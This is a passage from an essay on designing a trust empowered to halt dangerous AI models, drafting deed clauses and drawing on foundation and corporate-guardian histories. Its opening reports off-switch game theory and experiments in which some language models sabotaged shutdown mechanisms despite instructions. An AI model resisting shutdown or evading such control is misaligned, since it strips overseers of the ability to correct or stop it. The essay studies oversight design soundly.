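Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled part of this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Let U be the value of the action to the human, which the robot does not know. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is worth

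E[max(U, 0)]

which is the average value of U when the human blocks every harmful action. Suppose that U is equally likely to be 10 or −8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average and switching off is worth 0, but waiting is worth 5. The robot therefore has a good reason to leave the off switch alone. The reason disappears if the robot is certain of U, because the human's decision then tells it nothing.

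An AI interpreter that is sure it understands the founding purpose better than the trustees do is in that position. A further difficulty, shown in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Andrew Garber and colleagues, 2025), is that an AI that knows things the human doesn't can sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown, even if both want the same outcome and the human reasons perfectly. Future trustees will often know less than the systems they oversee.

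In experiments, the wording of instructions has affected whether models resist shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave models simple tasks and warned them that a shutdown was coming. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks, in some cases even after being told not to interfere. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda re-examined the setup in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the task. This suggests that the models were confused about priorities rather than trying to survive. That is less reassuring in the case of an interpreter, whose whole job is to decide what unclear instructions mean.

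Using AI to interpret the deed also creates a new risk of capture, because whoever writes the trustees' question could influence the answer without changing the deed. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) found that models' answers to questions of legal meaning depended heavily on the question's wording.

One response is to have the model obey a halt regardless of its own view of its purpose. Anthropic took this approach in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Anthropic asks Claude to accept a legitimate order to pause even when Claude disagrees, and to voice its objections instead of resisting, because training may have given it mistaken values without anyone noticing. This avoids the circle if the training works, but it provides no proof that the training worked.

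The trustees can still learn something from an AI system if they treat its warnings and its reassurances differently. Suppose that 1% of models are dangerous, that a dangerous model calls itself safe 95% of the time, and that a safe one does so 99% of the time. A reassurance then lowers the chance of danger only from 1% to 0.96%, while a warning raises it to 4.8%. Using a model from another developer would help, unless similar training had given both models similar faults.

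### The duration clause

The settlor adds a seventh clause:

*7. (a) This trust has no end date, and the developer's promises last as long as the trust does. The Court of Chancery may end it if nobody bound by those promises has kept, built or run an AI model for ten years.*

*(b) Every twenty years, the enforcers shall form a panel of fifteen adults, drawn by lot from across the United States. It shall hear the trustees, the enforcers and the developer, and may consider every cost of keeping the trust. If at least ten members vote to end the trust, a new panel shall meet five years later. The trust ends if at least ten members of that panel agree. Otherwise it continues.*

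*(c) When three trustees suspend a model because it is dangerous, the suspension lasts one year. They may renew it any number of times, and shall vote on renewal at least 60 days before it ends. In estimating the danger from a suspended model, they shall assume that it is running. They may not order the developer to delete a model.*

*(d) Only people may hold office under this deed, vote, make the trustees' estimates or decide what the deed means. They may use AI systems to look for evidence, but no AI system's opinion is a sufficient reason to leave a model running.*

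Paragraph (b) lets the living end the trust, but the developer cannot end it by stalling. Nobody can lobby the panel's members before the draw, although the developer could still pay for years of advertising. If members vote as they would have done beforehand, two panels in a row will end the trust only about 2% of the time when the public is evenly divided, 16% when 60% of the public want to end it, and 88% when 80% do. Jefferson would have objected to the result at 60%, because he thought a clear majority of the living should not have to keep following rules set by the dead.

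The 60 days in paragraph (c) give the enforcers time to go to court if captured trustees plan to let a suspension lapse. Paragraph (d) may work less well over time. Within a few decades, people may be unable to assess a new model without relying on AI at almost every step, and the deed cannot stop a future judge from asking an AI system what paragraph (d) means.

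## Foundations that departed from their founders' instructions

The example trust now has a purpose, successors, enforcers and rules for change, but nobody has tested them. American foundations have worked under similar provisions for about a century. People who argue that a founder's instructions do not last most often cite the Ford, Barnes and Robertson foundations. In each case, the people accused of abandoning the founder had a serious defence.

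### Ford: a purpose that excluded almost nothing

Edsel Ford, president of the Ford Motor Company, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. Under its charter, according to the foundation, the money was for "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare", which covers nearly everything a charity can do. Tax helps explain why the founders specified so little. *Ford Foundation Is Established* (Place, 2023) describes the foundation as a shelter against the Revenue Act of 1935. The family could leave it non-voting shares and keep control of the company. When the foundation first published its accounts, in the early 1950s, Time reported assets of about $493 million, mostly in non-voting Ford stock.

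Edsel Ford died in 1943 and his father Henry in 1947, and their bequests made the Ford Foundation the largest in the world. Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, and the other trustees asked a committee under the lawyer H. Rowan Gaither what to do with the money. It recommended international work on poverty, democracy, peace and education, and the trustees unanimously agreed in 1949. Over the next 25 years the foundation loosened its ties to the family as outsiders took most of the board seats, the head office moved from Michigan to New York, and the trustees sold the Ford shares.

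By the 1970s Henry Ford II was the only family member on the Ford Foundation's board. Capital Research Center's *Ford Abandons Detroit*, a hostile account from a conservative group, describes how the foundation's president repeatedly refused to help the Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit. The foundation eventually gave the hospital $100 million and made clear it would give no more. Another trustee thought Henry Ford II should have had to fight for the money, and asked whether any other hospital had received as much. Trustees who make a founder's family argue for a grant may be neglecting the founder or properly scrutinizing the request.

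Ford resigned by letter on 11 December 1976. He called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that it was hard to find any recognition of this in its work. The New York Times put the story on its front page a month later, and Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* reports that conservative donors took the letter as a warning. The letter helped persuade John Olin to limit the life of his own foundation. It had less effect inside the Ford Foundation. Stars and Stripes (1977) reported that staff discussed it widely but reached no consensus, and that many thought Ford should have stayed on the board if he felt so strongly.

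Fleishman (2018), in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II’s Foundation Resignation*, argues that trustees cannot depart from an intention that nobody wrote down. Henry Ford II had appointed the Gaither committee and helped choose the Ford Foundation's presidents. In 1973 he still thought the committee's report was good and blamed himself for what followed, saying, "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board". Even the Capital Research Center accepts that the founders placed no restrictions on the foundation.

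Fleishman is right about the charter, but his argument also shows that a charter like that can do little to bind later trustees. Ford had asked the trustees to consider how the foundation could strengthen the economic system that had paid for it. Almost forty years later the foundation's president, Darren Walker, used the same passage to support a programme against inequality, because he thought capitalism needed a stronger safety net. Conservative readers had taken it to mean the opposite, and the text does not settle who is right. If the example trust existed "to benefit the public", trustees who never halted a dangerous model could likewise claim that they were giving the public useful technology.

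### Barnes: precise instructions and no money

Albert Barnes made his fortune from an antiseptic and spent much of it on paintings by Renoir, Cézanne and Matisse. In 1922 he created a foundation to teach people about art, with a $6 million endowment and a gallery in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia. Unlike the vague Ford charter, his instructions were detailed. After his death the trustees could not lend or sell any picture in the collection, according to the extract in ArtsJournal's *Albert Barnes Shaken Foundation* (2023), and every painting had to stay where he had hung it. Months before he died in 1951, Barnes gave Lincoln University, a small, historically Black college, the right to nominate four of the five trustees.

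These instructions helped bankrupt the foundation. Barnes had restricted how the trustees could invest, and Goldman, in *Just What the Doctor Ordered*, blames those restrictions and decades of litigation for draining the endowment. Limits on visitors held down ticket income. In the 1990s a court allowed a single international tour of 80 works to pay for repairs, but by 1998 the foundation had spent the last of its endowment, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court Ruling Could Influence Restrictions Donors Place on Bequests*.

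Three larger foundations, Pew, Lenfest and Annenberg, then offered to help raise $150 million. Their main conditions were that the gallery move to the centre of Philadelphia and that the board grow from five trustees to fifteen. In September 2002 the Barnes trustees asked a county court for permission to make both changes.

Lincoln University opposed the plan because it would lose its majority on the board, but it dropped its opposition in 2003. The EDU Ledger's *Quid Pro Quo Deal Allows Lincoln to Renovate Its Image* describes a bargain with Governor Edward Rendell and the state's Attorney General, Mike Fisher, that brought the university millions of dollars in public money for its campus. In return, Lincoln agreed to nominate five of the fifteen board members, which reduced its share of the board from 80% to a third.

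That left Fisher, whom the law expected to represent the public and defend the terms of the gift. He had fought a charity's trustees in court in the Hershey dispute, but in this case he supported the foundation's trustees. Judge Stanley Ott sharply criticized this in his first opinion, in January 2004, writing that Fisher's office had "merely sat as second chair to counsel for The Foundation" and had left the court to question the finances by itself.

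Ott approved the larger board at once, as a change to the trust's administration. Before ruling on the move, he told the foundation to find out whether it could raise $50 million by selling land and art not on display, and to show that no smaller change would be enough. He permitted the move in December 2004 after six days of hearings, although he still doubted the fundraising targets. A group of students could argue against the plan but had no right to appeal, and Ott later turned away other opponents for lack of standing, most recently in 2011, according to the Center for Art Law's *The Friends of the Barnes*. The new gallery opened in May 2012.

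The foundation's defenders can point out that the school could not teach anyone if it went bankrupt. It still provides education in art, its founding purpose, and the new building reproduces the old rooms with the paintings in the same arrangement. Goldman, who openly wanted the move, adds that Barnes never expressly prohibited one. If the trust became impossible to run, Barnes wanted its property to go to an institution in "Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, or its suburbs". The move also had good results. Rustow, in *What Has Been Lost at the Barnes*, counts close to two million visitors in the first seven years and describes the endowment as healthy.

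But the move was necessary mainly because the donors made it a condition. Goldman thinks that without that condition the trustees would probably not have asked to move, and that the court would almost certainly have refused if they had. Other money might have been available. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge again rejects foes of Barnes move* (2008) reports that the county offered $50 million to keep the gallery in Merion, though only after Ott's ruling. A donor who offers to rescue desperate trustees can choose which of the founder's instructions they must abandon.

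By 2012 the foundation had gone to court at least 20 times to alter its terms, according to WHYY's *Barnes move leaves tangled legal legacy, lingering hard feelings*. The changes continued after the move. In 2023 another judge let it lend up to 20 paintings at a time, and again nobody with standing opposed the request, as ARCS's *The Barnes Foundation can lend its artwork, court rules* notes. The foundation was no longer short of money by then. Its lawyers argued that lending would serve education, the broad purpose in the indenture, and on that basis the judge relaxed a specific rule that Barnes had written to protect the collection.

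### Robertson: an enforcer that settled

Marie Robertson, an heir to the A&P grocery fortune, gave $35 million in 1961 for Princeton University to train graduate students for government service. The money went to a separate Robertson Foundation, where Princeton chose four of the seven trustees and the family chose three. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Robertson vs Princeton vs Donor Intent* notes that this structure gave the family standing to sue, which donors of restricted gifts ordinarily lack.

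Her son William and other relatives used it in 2002. They accused Princeton of spending the money on other things and of sending too few graduates into government. They also objected when the board hired Princeton's own investment company to manage the fund. The fund grew under that company from $561 million in 2004 to more than $900 million in June 2008, according to Princeton University's *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement* (2008). This growth is a good answer to the complaint about investment, but it doesn't show whether the university spent the money as Robertson wished.

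The two sides settled in December 2008, a few weeks before the trial. Princeton agreed to pay $90 million plus interest to foundations that the family controlled, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Robertson lawsuit settled*. About $40 million covered the family's legal costs, and the other $50 million was for a new foundation with the same charter and no connection to Princeton. All of it came from the Robertson Foundation's own funds, so Marie Robertson's gift covered the family's legal costs in the dispute over her intentions.

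Princeton University maintained that the gift's purpose had never changed, and no court found otherwise. A small number of recruits does not prove that it misused the money, because a university can prepare people for government but cannot make them apply or make agencies hire them. Princeton said it settled because a trial and appeals would have cost each side more than $20 million. The family had a similar reason for settling. Its lawyer told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*A Bitter End*) that the heirs feared years of appeals even if they won, because "Princeton has a 1,000-year view of the world".

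For anyone designing an enforcer, the terms of the settlement matter more than the sum. The settlement dissolved the Robertson Foundation, which ended the family's three seats and removed the basis of its standing to sue. The family's new foundation received about 7% of what the old one was worth at the time. Princeton, the accused party, kept about 87% and now holds it for the same purpose "as understood and interpreted by Princeton", in the university's words.

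### Carlsberg: a foundation that kept its purpose

The Danish brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 with a million kroner. It was to run the Carlsberg Laboratory and support research in the natural sciences, mathematics, philosophy, history and linguistics. According to the foundation's own *Timeline*, it still supports basic research. Its purpose is specific enough for an outsider to check the grants against it.

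Jacobsen asked the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters to appoint a board of five professors from among its members, rather than letting the board choose its own successors. The academy still appoints the board. The academy's members are researchers, so they want money to go to research whether or not they care about Jacobsen's wishes. Lincoln University had little connection with art and badly needed money for its own campus, so it had less reason to insist on Barnes's rules.

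The Carlsberg Foundation also had an income that did not depend on outside donors. Its board must keep a majority of the votes in the brewing company, according to its *Ownership of Carlsberg A/S*, and no donor has been able to attach conditions to a rescue. This was partly luck, because the brewery could have failed. Barnes endowed his foundation generously at the start but left its trustees no way to replace what they spent, which made it vulnerable to a rescue with conditions.

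Jacobsen's successors have regularly amended his original charter, partly so that the foundation could remain the majority owner. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Our charter* explains that each change needs the approval of the board, the academy and the Danish Business Authority, a public body. The Barnes trustees also changed their rules many times, but usually after running into trouble, and by 2004 the people who should have questioned them had agreed not to.

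| | Founding purpose | Who chose the trustees | Who could oppose a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Almost any charitable use | The sitting trustees, mostly outsiders by the end | The state, but the charter gave it little to enforce |
| Barnes | Education in art, with detailed rules | Lincoln University, until it gave up its majority | The Attorney General, who supported the change |
| Robertson | Training for government service | Princeton, for a majority of seats | The family, which settled |
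| Carlsberg | Research in named fields | An academy of researchers | The academy and a public authority |

The clearest difference between the foundation that kept its purpose and the others is who appointed the trustees. By the time of each American dispute, the people who chose most of the trustees had priorities of their own, whereas the Danish academy's priorities matched the founder's. Precise wording does not explain the difference, since Barnes wrote the most precise rules, and financial pressure was decisive only at the Barnes. Four cases are far too few to prove that appointments are the cause.

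### How often founders lose

Nobody knows how common such departures are. These cases are famous because something went wrong, and many of the people who collect them are arguing for a position. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of mostly conservative donors, reports new violations in its *Donor Intent Watch*. Shaw (2024), in *They Shouldn’t Have Created Charitable Foundations*, writes that the Ford Foundation had "gone rogue", although she grants that some other foundations stayed true to their founders' intentions. People who defend the foundations have interests too. Fleishman, who argues for perpetual foundations, was once a foundation executive, and the historian who wrote Inside Philanthropy's article discloses that the Ford Foundation has supported his research.

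A list of failures can give only a minimum rate. The United States has roughly 100,000 private foundations. If advocates documented 50 that clearly betrayed their founders' instructions, they would have shown a failure rate of at least 0.05%, but the true figure could be 1% or 40%. Such a list also cannot show what causes failure. Judging whether a vague charter like Ford's makes failure more likely requires knowing how many foundations with vague charters never had a dispute. Even the Buck Trust, where the founder's restriction held, is well known only because its trustee tried to escape that restriction.

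There seems to be no systematic study of how often foundations abandon their purpose. The nearest evidence is Galle's finding that administrative costs rise after the last living donor dies, but this measures how comfortable managers are, not how loyal they are to the cause. Trammell's estimate of 0.5% a year was a rough judgment. A proper study would draw a random sample from old registers, including foundations that have since closed, and ask people who did not know the outcome to compare each foundation's grants with its charter. This method would still have trouble with the Ford Foundation, because almost any grant fits its charter.

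### What carries over to a right to halt

The Barnes case supports clause 6(e) of the example deed, which requires the trustees to ask for an opposing lawyer if neither enforcer objects to a change. Ott had nobody in that role with the powers of a full party. The case also shows a weakness in clause 4(b), under which three universities help to choose the trustees. Lincoln had buildings to repair and the state offered to pay, so it had a reason to give up its majority even without corruption. A developer could similarly offer to fund a new laboratory for a university that values it more than its seat on an appointment panel.

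Jacobsen's solution is hard to copy because few respectable bodies gain when an AI model stops, whereas researchers gain when a foundation pays for research. The developer's rivals would gain from a shutdown, but for the wrong reason. An insurer liable for disasters would have a better motive, but no insurer could cover a loss of $10 trillion. An insurer that also covered the developer's profits would want the models to keep running.

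The Robertson settlement exposes a different gap. Clause 5 obliges the enforcers to sue but does not stop them from settling on bad terms when they are tired or short of money. The settlor adds an eighth clause:

*8. (a) Nobody may accept money for this trust on condition that the deed or a decision under it changes.*

*(b) If a body that appoints anyone under this deed accepts money or another benefit for giving up that right, or for using it in a particular way, the Court of Chancery shall name a similar body to replace it.*

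*(c) An enforcer may settle a case only if the Court of Chancery approves, after hearing the other enforcer. The court may not approve terms that reduce the trustees' duties or either enforcer's right to sue.*

Paragraph (a) could leave the trust without money if its investments fail, and the developer would benefit most. The settlor can reduce that risk by giving the trustees freedom to invest, which Barnes did not do. Paragraph (b) can be enforced only against bargains that somebody discovers.

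The foundations are a poor guide to how much harm could result if future holders of AI shutdown authority departed from its original purpose. The foundations may have misdirected money, but they did so over decades, and much of the money still did some good. They could also change course again. The Ford Foundation, for example, added Henry Ford II's grandson to its board in 2019 and has committed nearly $380 million to Detroit and the surrounding area since the city's bankruptcy, according to Ford and Walker in *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended*.

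A shutdown trust that fails to halt a dangerous model may not get a second chance. In the earlier turnover arithmetic, a body with a reasonable means of correction was faithful in 67% of terms. A foundation with that record would spend about two thirds of its money as its founder wished. If a shutdown trust with the same record faced one truly dangerous model in a century, there would be a 33% chance that its trustees were unfaithful at the time, and correcting them in the following term would be too late. Pressure from the developer then would raise that chance.

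Courts are also slow. The court took more than two years to decide the Barnes petition, and the Robertson suit lasted six years without reaching trial. Those delays were expensive, but the paintings and most of the money were still there at the end. If a court took as long to rule on a dangerous model, the disaster might happen before the ruling.

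## Guardian bodies with a power to block: Ben & Jerry's, Reuters and Dow Jones

The trustees of a shutdown trust can only tell somebody to stop, unlike grant-making foundations, which spend money. The closest business equivalents to these trustees are bodies that can block certain decisions by a company's owners. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, the news agency Reuters, and Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, each had one. All three bodies eventually faced an owner or would-be owner with a strong reason to bypass them.

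### The ice cream board

Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The founders of Ben & Jerry's, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, had used the company to campaign for progressive causes, and Unilever promised to let this continue. The merger agreement and related documents, which Fried and Reiter describe, gave Ben & Jerry's an eleven-seat board. Nine seats were for independent directors, who chose their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of them asked it to.

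Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's finances and operations and appointed its chief executive, but the board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission. The board could also stop the chief executive from licensing the brand, launching a product or changing product standards if a majority reasonably thought this would damage the brand's essential character. These powers had no end date. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," said Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, according to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief that gives the former directors' side of the later dispute.

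For about twenty years the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In 2008 the board objected to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and by the board's account Unilever backed down. They fell out publicly in July 2021, after the board decided that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the company's values. Ben & Jerry's told its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, that it would not renew his licence at the end of 2022. The announcement added that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had those words added without the board's agreement, and the staff who ran the website worked for him.

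Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board went to court on 5 July, after the transfer had closed. The merger agreement stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage and that Ben & Jerry's could obtain an injunction, but in August a judge refused one because he found the feared harm too speculative.

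The two sides settled that December. Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights groups, which the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. It later added $2 million a year for at least ten years for Palestinian almond farmers. Unilever rejected Mittal's first choice of recipients, and an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had also blocked its statements on Gaza. Unilever denied the claims.

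Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board. The directors call this a removal, which the merger agreement allowed only at the request of a majority of them, while the defendants call it a lawful application of governance rules, according to BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

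On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. Stempel (2026), in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, reports that the judge found the merger agreement gave neither the directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf. The dismissed claims included most of those about the company's political activism, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue for the missed payments in their own right.

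Five days later the company announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. Magnum has accused her of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

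Although Unilever could not wait for the board's powers to expire, its successor found a way to change who held them. A court may still find the eligibility rules unlawful, but none of the old directors has sat on the board since early 2026, so they cannot block anything the owner does in the meantime.

### A share that could outvote every other

The owners of Reuters adopted a set of trust principles in 1941, partly to protect wartime news from government influence. The first was that Reuters should never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction". When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, its articles of association barred anyone from holding 15% or more of the shares and gave a single special share to a new body, the Reuters Founders Share Company. If anyone tried to take control of Reuters or to change the protected articles, that share carried enough votes to outvote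 all the other shareholders.

A nomination committee selected the directors of the Founders Share Company, known as the Reuters trustees. The committee included people from the news industry and from Reuters, and two members appointed after consultation with the European Court of Human Rights. An investor who wanted to change the trustees would have had to persuade several unrelated groups, much as a developer would under clause 4(b) of the example deed.

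In May 2007 the Thomson Corporation, a Canadian information company, agreed to buy Reuters for about £8.7 billion. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own about 53% of the combined business, more than three times the limit. The trustees could have stopped the deal, but they waived the limit for Woodbridge as long as the family controlled it, and Woodbridge promised to use its votes to support the principles. The merger closed in April 2008.

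Pehr Gyllenhammar, who chaired the trustees, argued that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters was too weak to survive by itself. Reuters had made heavy losses in 2002 and cut thousands of jobs, but it had returned to profit well before the offer, so its survival was less clearly at stake in 2007 than he implied. Shareholders also wanted the premium that Thomson was offering, and the trustees would have had to justify denying it to them.

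The waiver may still have been right. The trustees gave up a rule about ownership to protect the independence of the news, and the Founders Share Company kept its special share in the merged group. Reuters has also kept its reputation for impartial reporting, although nobody can know what it would have published with scattered owners. But because the trustees could waive the limit, it did not bind them in the case that mattered most. A shutdown trust could face the same choice if a struggling developer found a rich buyer who refused to be bound by the developer's promises. Clause 6(c) forbids the trustees to release the developer from those promises, so they would have to refuse even if the buyer had much better safety engineers.

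### An editor who resigned

The Bancroft family controlled Dow Jones until 2007, when it sold the company to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation for about $5 billion. Some family members feared that Murdoch would interfere with The Wall Street Journal. News Corporation therefore signed an agreement that created a special committee of five outsiders. News Corporation could not appoint or dismiss the paper's managing editor or two other senior editors without the committee's approval. The two companies agreed on the first members, and the committee was to fill later vacancies itself.

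The test came in April 2008, about four months after the sale closed, when Marcus Brauchli, the managing editor, resigned after the new owners let him know that they wanted someone else. He left with a large financial settlement. The committee found out only after he had agreed to go. It complained that News Corporation should have told it earlier, but it did not sue, and within weeks it approved Robert Thomson, the owners' choice, to replace Brauchli.

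News Corporation could argue that a resignation is not a dismissal, and Brauchli said that new owners should be able to choose their own editor. The committee would have had trouble answering either point in court. Its purpose was to protect the editor from the owners, but Brauchli had accepted their terms and did not want his job back. Even a committee with a better contract might have lost, since nobody can force a person to stay in a job.

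Clause 5(d) of the example deed has a similar weakness. It stops the developer from punishing anyone who gives evidence to the enforcers, but the developer could still pay its head of safety to leave quietly. The enforcers would then lose their best source without any breach of the deed.

### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter see the Ben & Jerry's dispute as a warning for AI companies. They argue that a goal such as benefiting society is too open-ended for anyone to design a reward for pursuing it well. If investors also cannot replace the guardians, only the guardians' own consciences tie them to the investors or the mission. The guardians may then harm both at once, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

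Losses to investors alone would not prove failure, since a mission may be worth its cost. Fried and Reiter count Ben & Jerry's as a failure because the directors wanted to stop Zinger's sales but ended up making them permanent. Their second example is OpenAI, whose directors dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. Fried and Reiter favour a shareholder override like Anthropic's, which lets a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians.

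They also accuse the Ben & Jerry's board of departing from the company's founding purpose. The merger agreement let the mission evolve only in ways consistent with the company's "historical social mission", and listed priorities that included sustainability and opposition to artificial growth hormones in milk. The company's articles also called the mission "nonpartisan". But the articles included eliminating injustices in "international communities" among the mission's aims, and Ben & Jerry's Foundation points out that the company had campaigned on the Gulf War before Unilever bought it. Both readings of the mission are defensible, and the merger documents named no outside body to choose between them before the dispute reached court.

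Other scholars mostly worry that guardians will do too little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a Harvard Law Review chapter, describes the race to make money from AI that followed ChatGPT. According to Fried and Reiter's summary, it concludes that a drift towards profit may be "inevitable", partly because employees who own shares will care more about profit than about the mission. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but add that freeing guardians from investors does not make them wise.

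### How far the cases support the warning

The evidence of harm to Unilever's investors is weaker than the paper suggests. Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value soon after the 2021 announcement, but the company published disappointing results the same week, and the press report that Fried and Reiter cite blamed rising commodity prices. They also mention the departure of Unilever's chief executive, but the report they cite for it links it to a failed deal with GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. Several American states did order their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities because of the boycott. The largest sale for which Fried and Reiter give a figure, New York's, was $111 million, less than 0.1% of the company's value.

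The mission also did not fail as completely as "double trouble" implies. Without the board's decision, Zinger would probably have kept selling in the West Bank under a renewed licence. The decision left the board unable to refuse him later, but it took the English trademarks off his product and led to a promise of at least $20 million for Palestinian farmers. Fried and Reiter treat that money as a further cost, which the directors extracted for recipients they favoured. They have a point, because a body that trades its veto for donations has begun to use the veto for something other than its original purpose.

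The permanent sales came about because Unilever could transfer the business without the board's consent, or at least did so before a court could stop it. A board with a firmer legal hold on the trademarks might have got what it wanted, so this part of the case supports stronger guardians as much as removable ones. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest the directors may have misjudged the limits of their power. After two decades of settling disputes in private, the board also chose one of the most divisive subjects in politics for its first public fight.

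Their sample is very small. They find only three companies in which guardians can override investors for a mission that sharply conflicts with profit. Only two of these, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, gave investors no way to override the guardians, and both arrangements broke down. Even if only 40% of such arrangements broke down, there would be a 16% chance of seeing two out of two fail. Fried also discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, which is a reason to compare the paper's account with the directors' own.

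The choice of cases also affects the result, because the paper mostly examines the arrangements most likely to lead to conflict. Fried and Reiter set aside Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk because the bodies that control them need the companies' profits to pay for a school or for research. The distinction is sensible, and a shutdown trust resembles the cases they kept, since its trustees gain nothing when the developer does well.

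Fried and Reiter do not discuss Reuters or Dow Jones. The Reuters trustees could outvote investors, and investors could not dismiss them, so they look much like the guardians in the paper. Fried and Reiter could reply that Reuters sold impartial news, so following its principles was usually profitable. In 2007 its principles and profits conflicted because the ownership limit kept shareholders from accepting Thomson's money, and the trustees gave way. The Dow Jones committee also gave way. With Reuters and Dow Jones included, two of the four bodies did too much and two did too little, but these cases give no basis for estimating how common either failure is.

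The four cases support a narrower conclusion, that guardians can act rashly when nobody can correct them, so a settlor should not assume that inaction is the only danger. They don't show that shareholders should do the correcting. In a shutdown trust, shareholders would gain most from removing a trustee who was right to halt a model. The enforcers and the court can stop trustees who halt a model for an improper reason, and they have no money at stake in it.

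### Closing the ways around a refusal

The owners in these cases rarely defied a refusal openly. Unilever moved the business to someone else, Magnum changed the rules on who could be a director, and News Corporation persuaded the editor to leave. An AI developer could similarly let a sister company train a copy of a forbidden model, or release a model before the trustees knew it existed.

Early notice would have helped both the Ben & Jerry's board and the Dow Jones committee. A court can forbid a transfer much more easily than it can reverse one after the buyer has paid. Notice also has to leave enough time to act. Ben & Jerry's Foundation alleges that in March 2025 Unilever gave the board four days to respond to its plan to replace the chief executive, which it had considered for months. The example deed requires the trustees to estimate a model's danger before its release, but the developer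 has never promised to tell them that a release is coming.

Clause 3(d) already protects access to information better than the arrangement the Ben & Jerry's directors had. They say that Unilever withheld the papers they needed to judge the chief executive's removal, and that it ordered an audit of the foundation but has never shown them the report. They could only complain or sue. Under clause 3(d), a developer that withholds information loses the use of its model until it hands the information over.

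The foundation's position shows the danger of a guardian depending on the company for money. Unilever gave it more than $68 million over 24 years, then stopped the payments in 2025, saying that the foundation's trustees had resisted basic oversight. The foundation joined the lawsuit in March 2026, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026) reports that the foundation had lost its office by July and will suspend operations on 31 December unless a court rules in its favour. It expects the case to last into next year, so it may close before it learns whether the cut was lawful. The trustees of the example trust have their own fund, but it covers pay, staff and evaluators, not a lawsuit against a developer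 that ignores an order.

The guardians also need a right to sue in their own name. After the August ruling, Just Food quoted Magnum as saying that the former directors "had no right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's". They were officers of a company that somebody else owned, and they were trying to enforce a contract in that company's name. The example trust avoids this problem because the developer makes its promises directly to the trustees and has no power over who the trustees are.

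The settlor fills the remaining gaps with a ninth clause:

*9. (a) The trustees shall obtain these further promises from the developer: to tell them at least 60 days before it releases, sells or transfers an AI model; to tell them at least 30 days before the head of its safety work leaves, or as soon as it knows; to obey an order under clause 1 while it disputes that order in court; and not to help anyone build a similar model who has not made the promises in clause 2.*

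*(b) The trustees shall obtain all the developer's promises from any company that controls it, and from any company that it controls.*

*(c) The settlor gives the trustees a reserve of $40 million, which they may spend only on legal action to enforce these promises or to defend an order.*

*(d) No trustee or enforcer may ask the developer for anything, for any person or cause, in return for making, lifting or withholding an order. They may ask for measures that make a model safer.*

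The reserve roughly equals what the Robertson family spent on its lawsuit against Princeton. Paragraph (d) rules out a settlement like Unilever's, which ended a dispute over a veto with payments to good causes.

Paragraph (a) requires a developer to obey an order before contesting it, so the developer may lose months of revenue if the order is mistaken. The trustees have no money to compensate it, and some developers would refuse to sign for that reason alone. The last promise in the paragraph is also hard to enforce. It covers help that the company gives, but not what its engineers remember. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft together. If the engineers who built a halted model left together, they could start rebuilding it at a company that had promised the trustees nothing.

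## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

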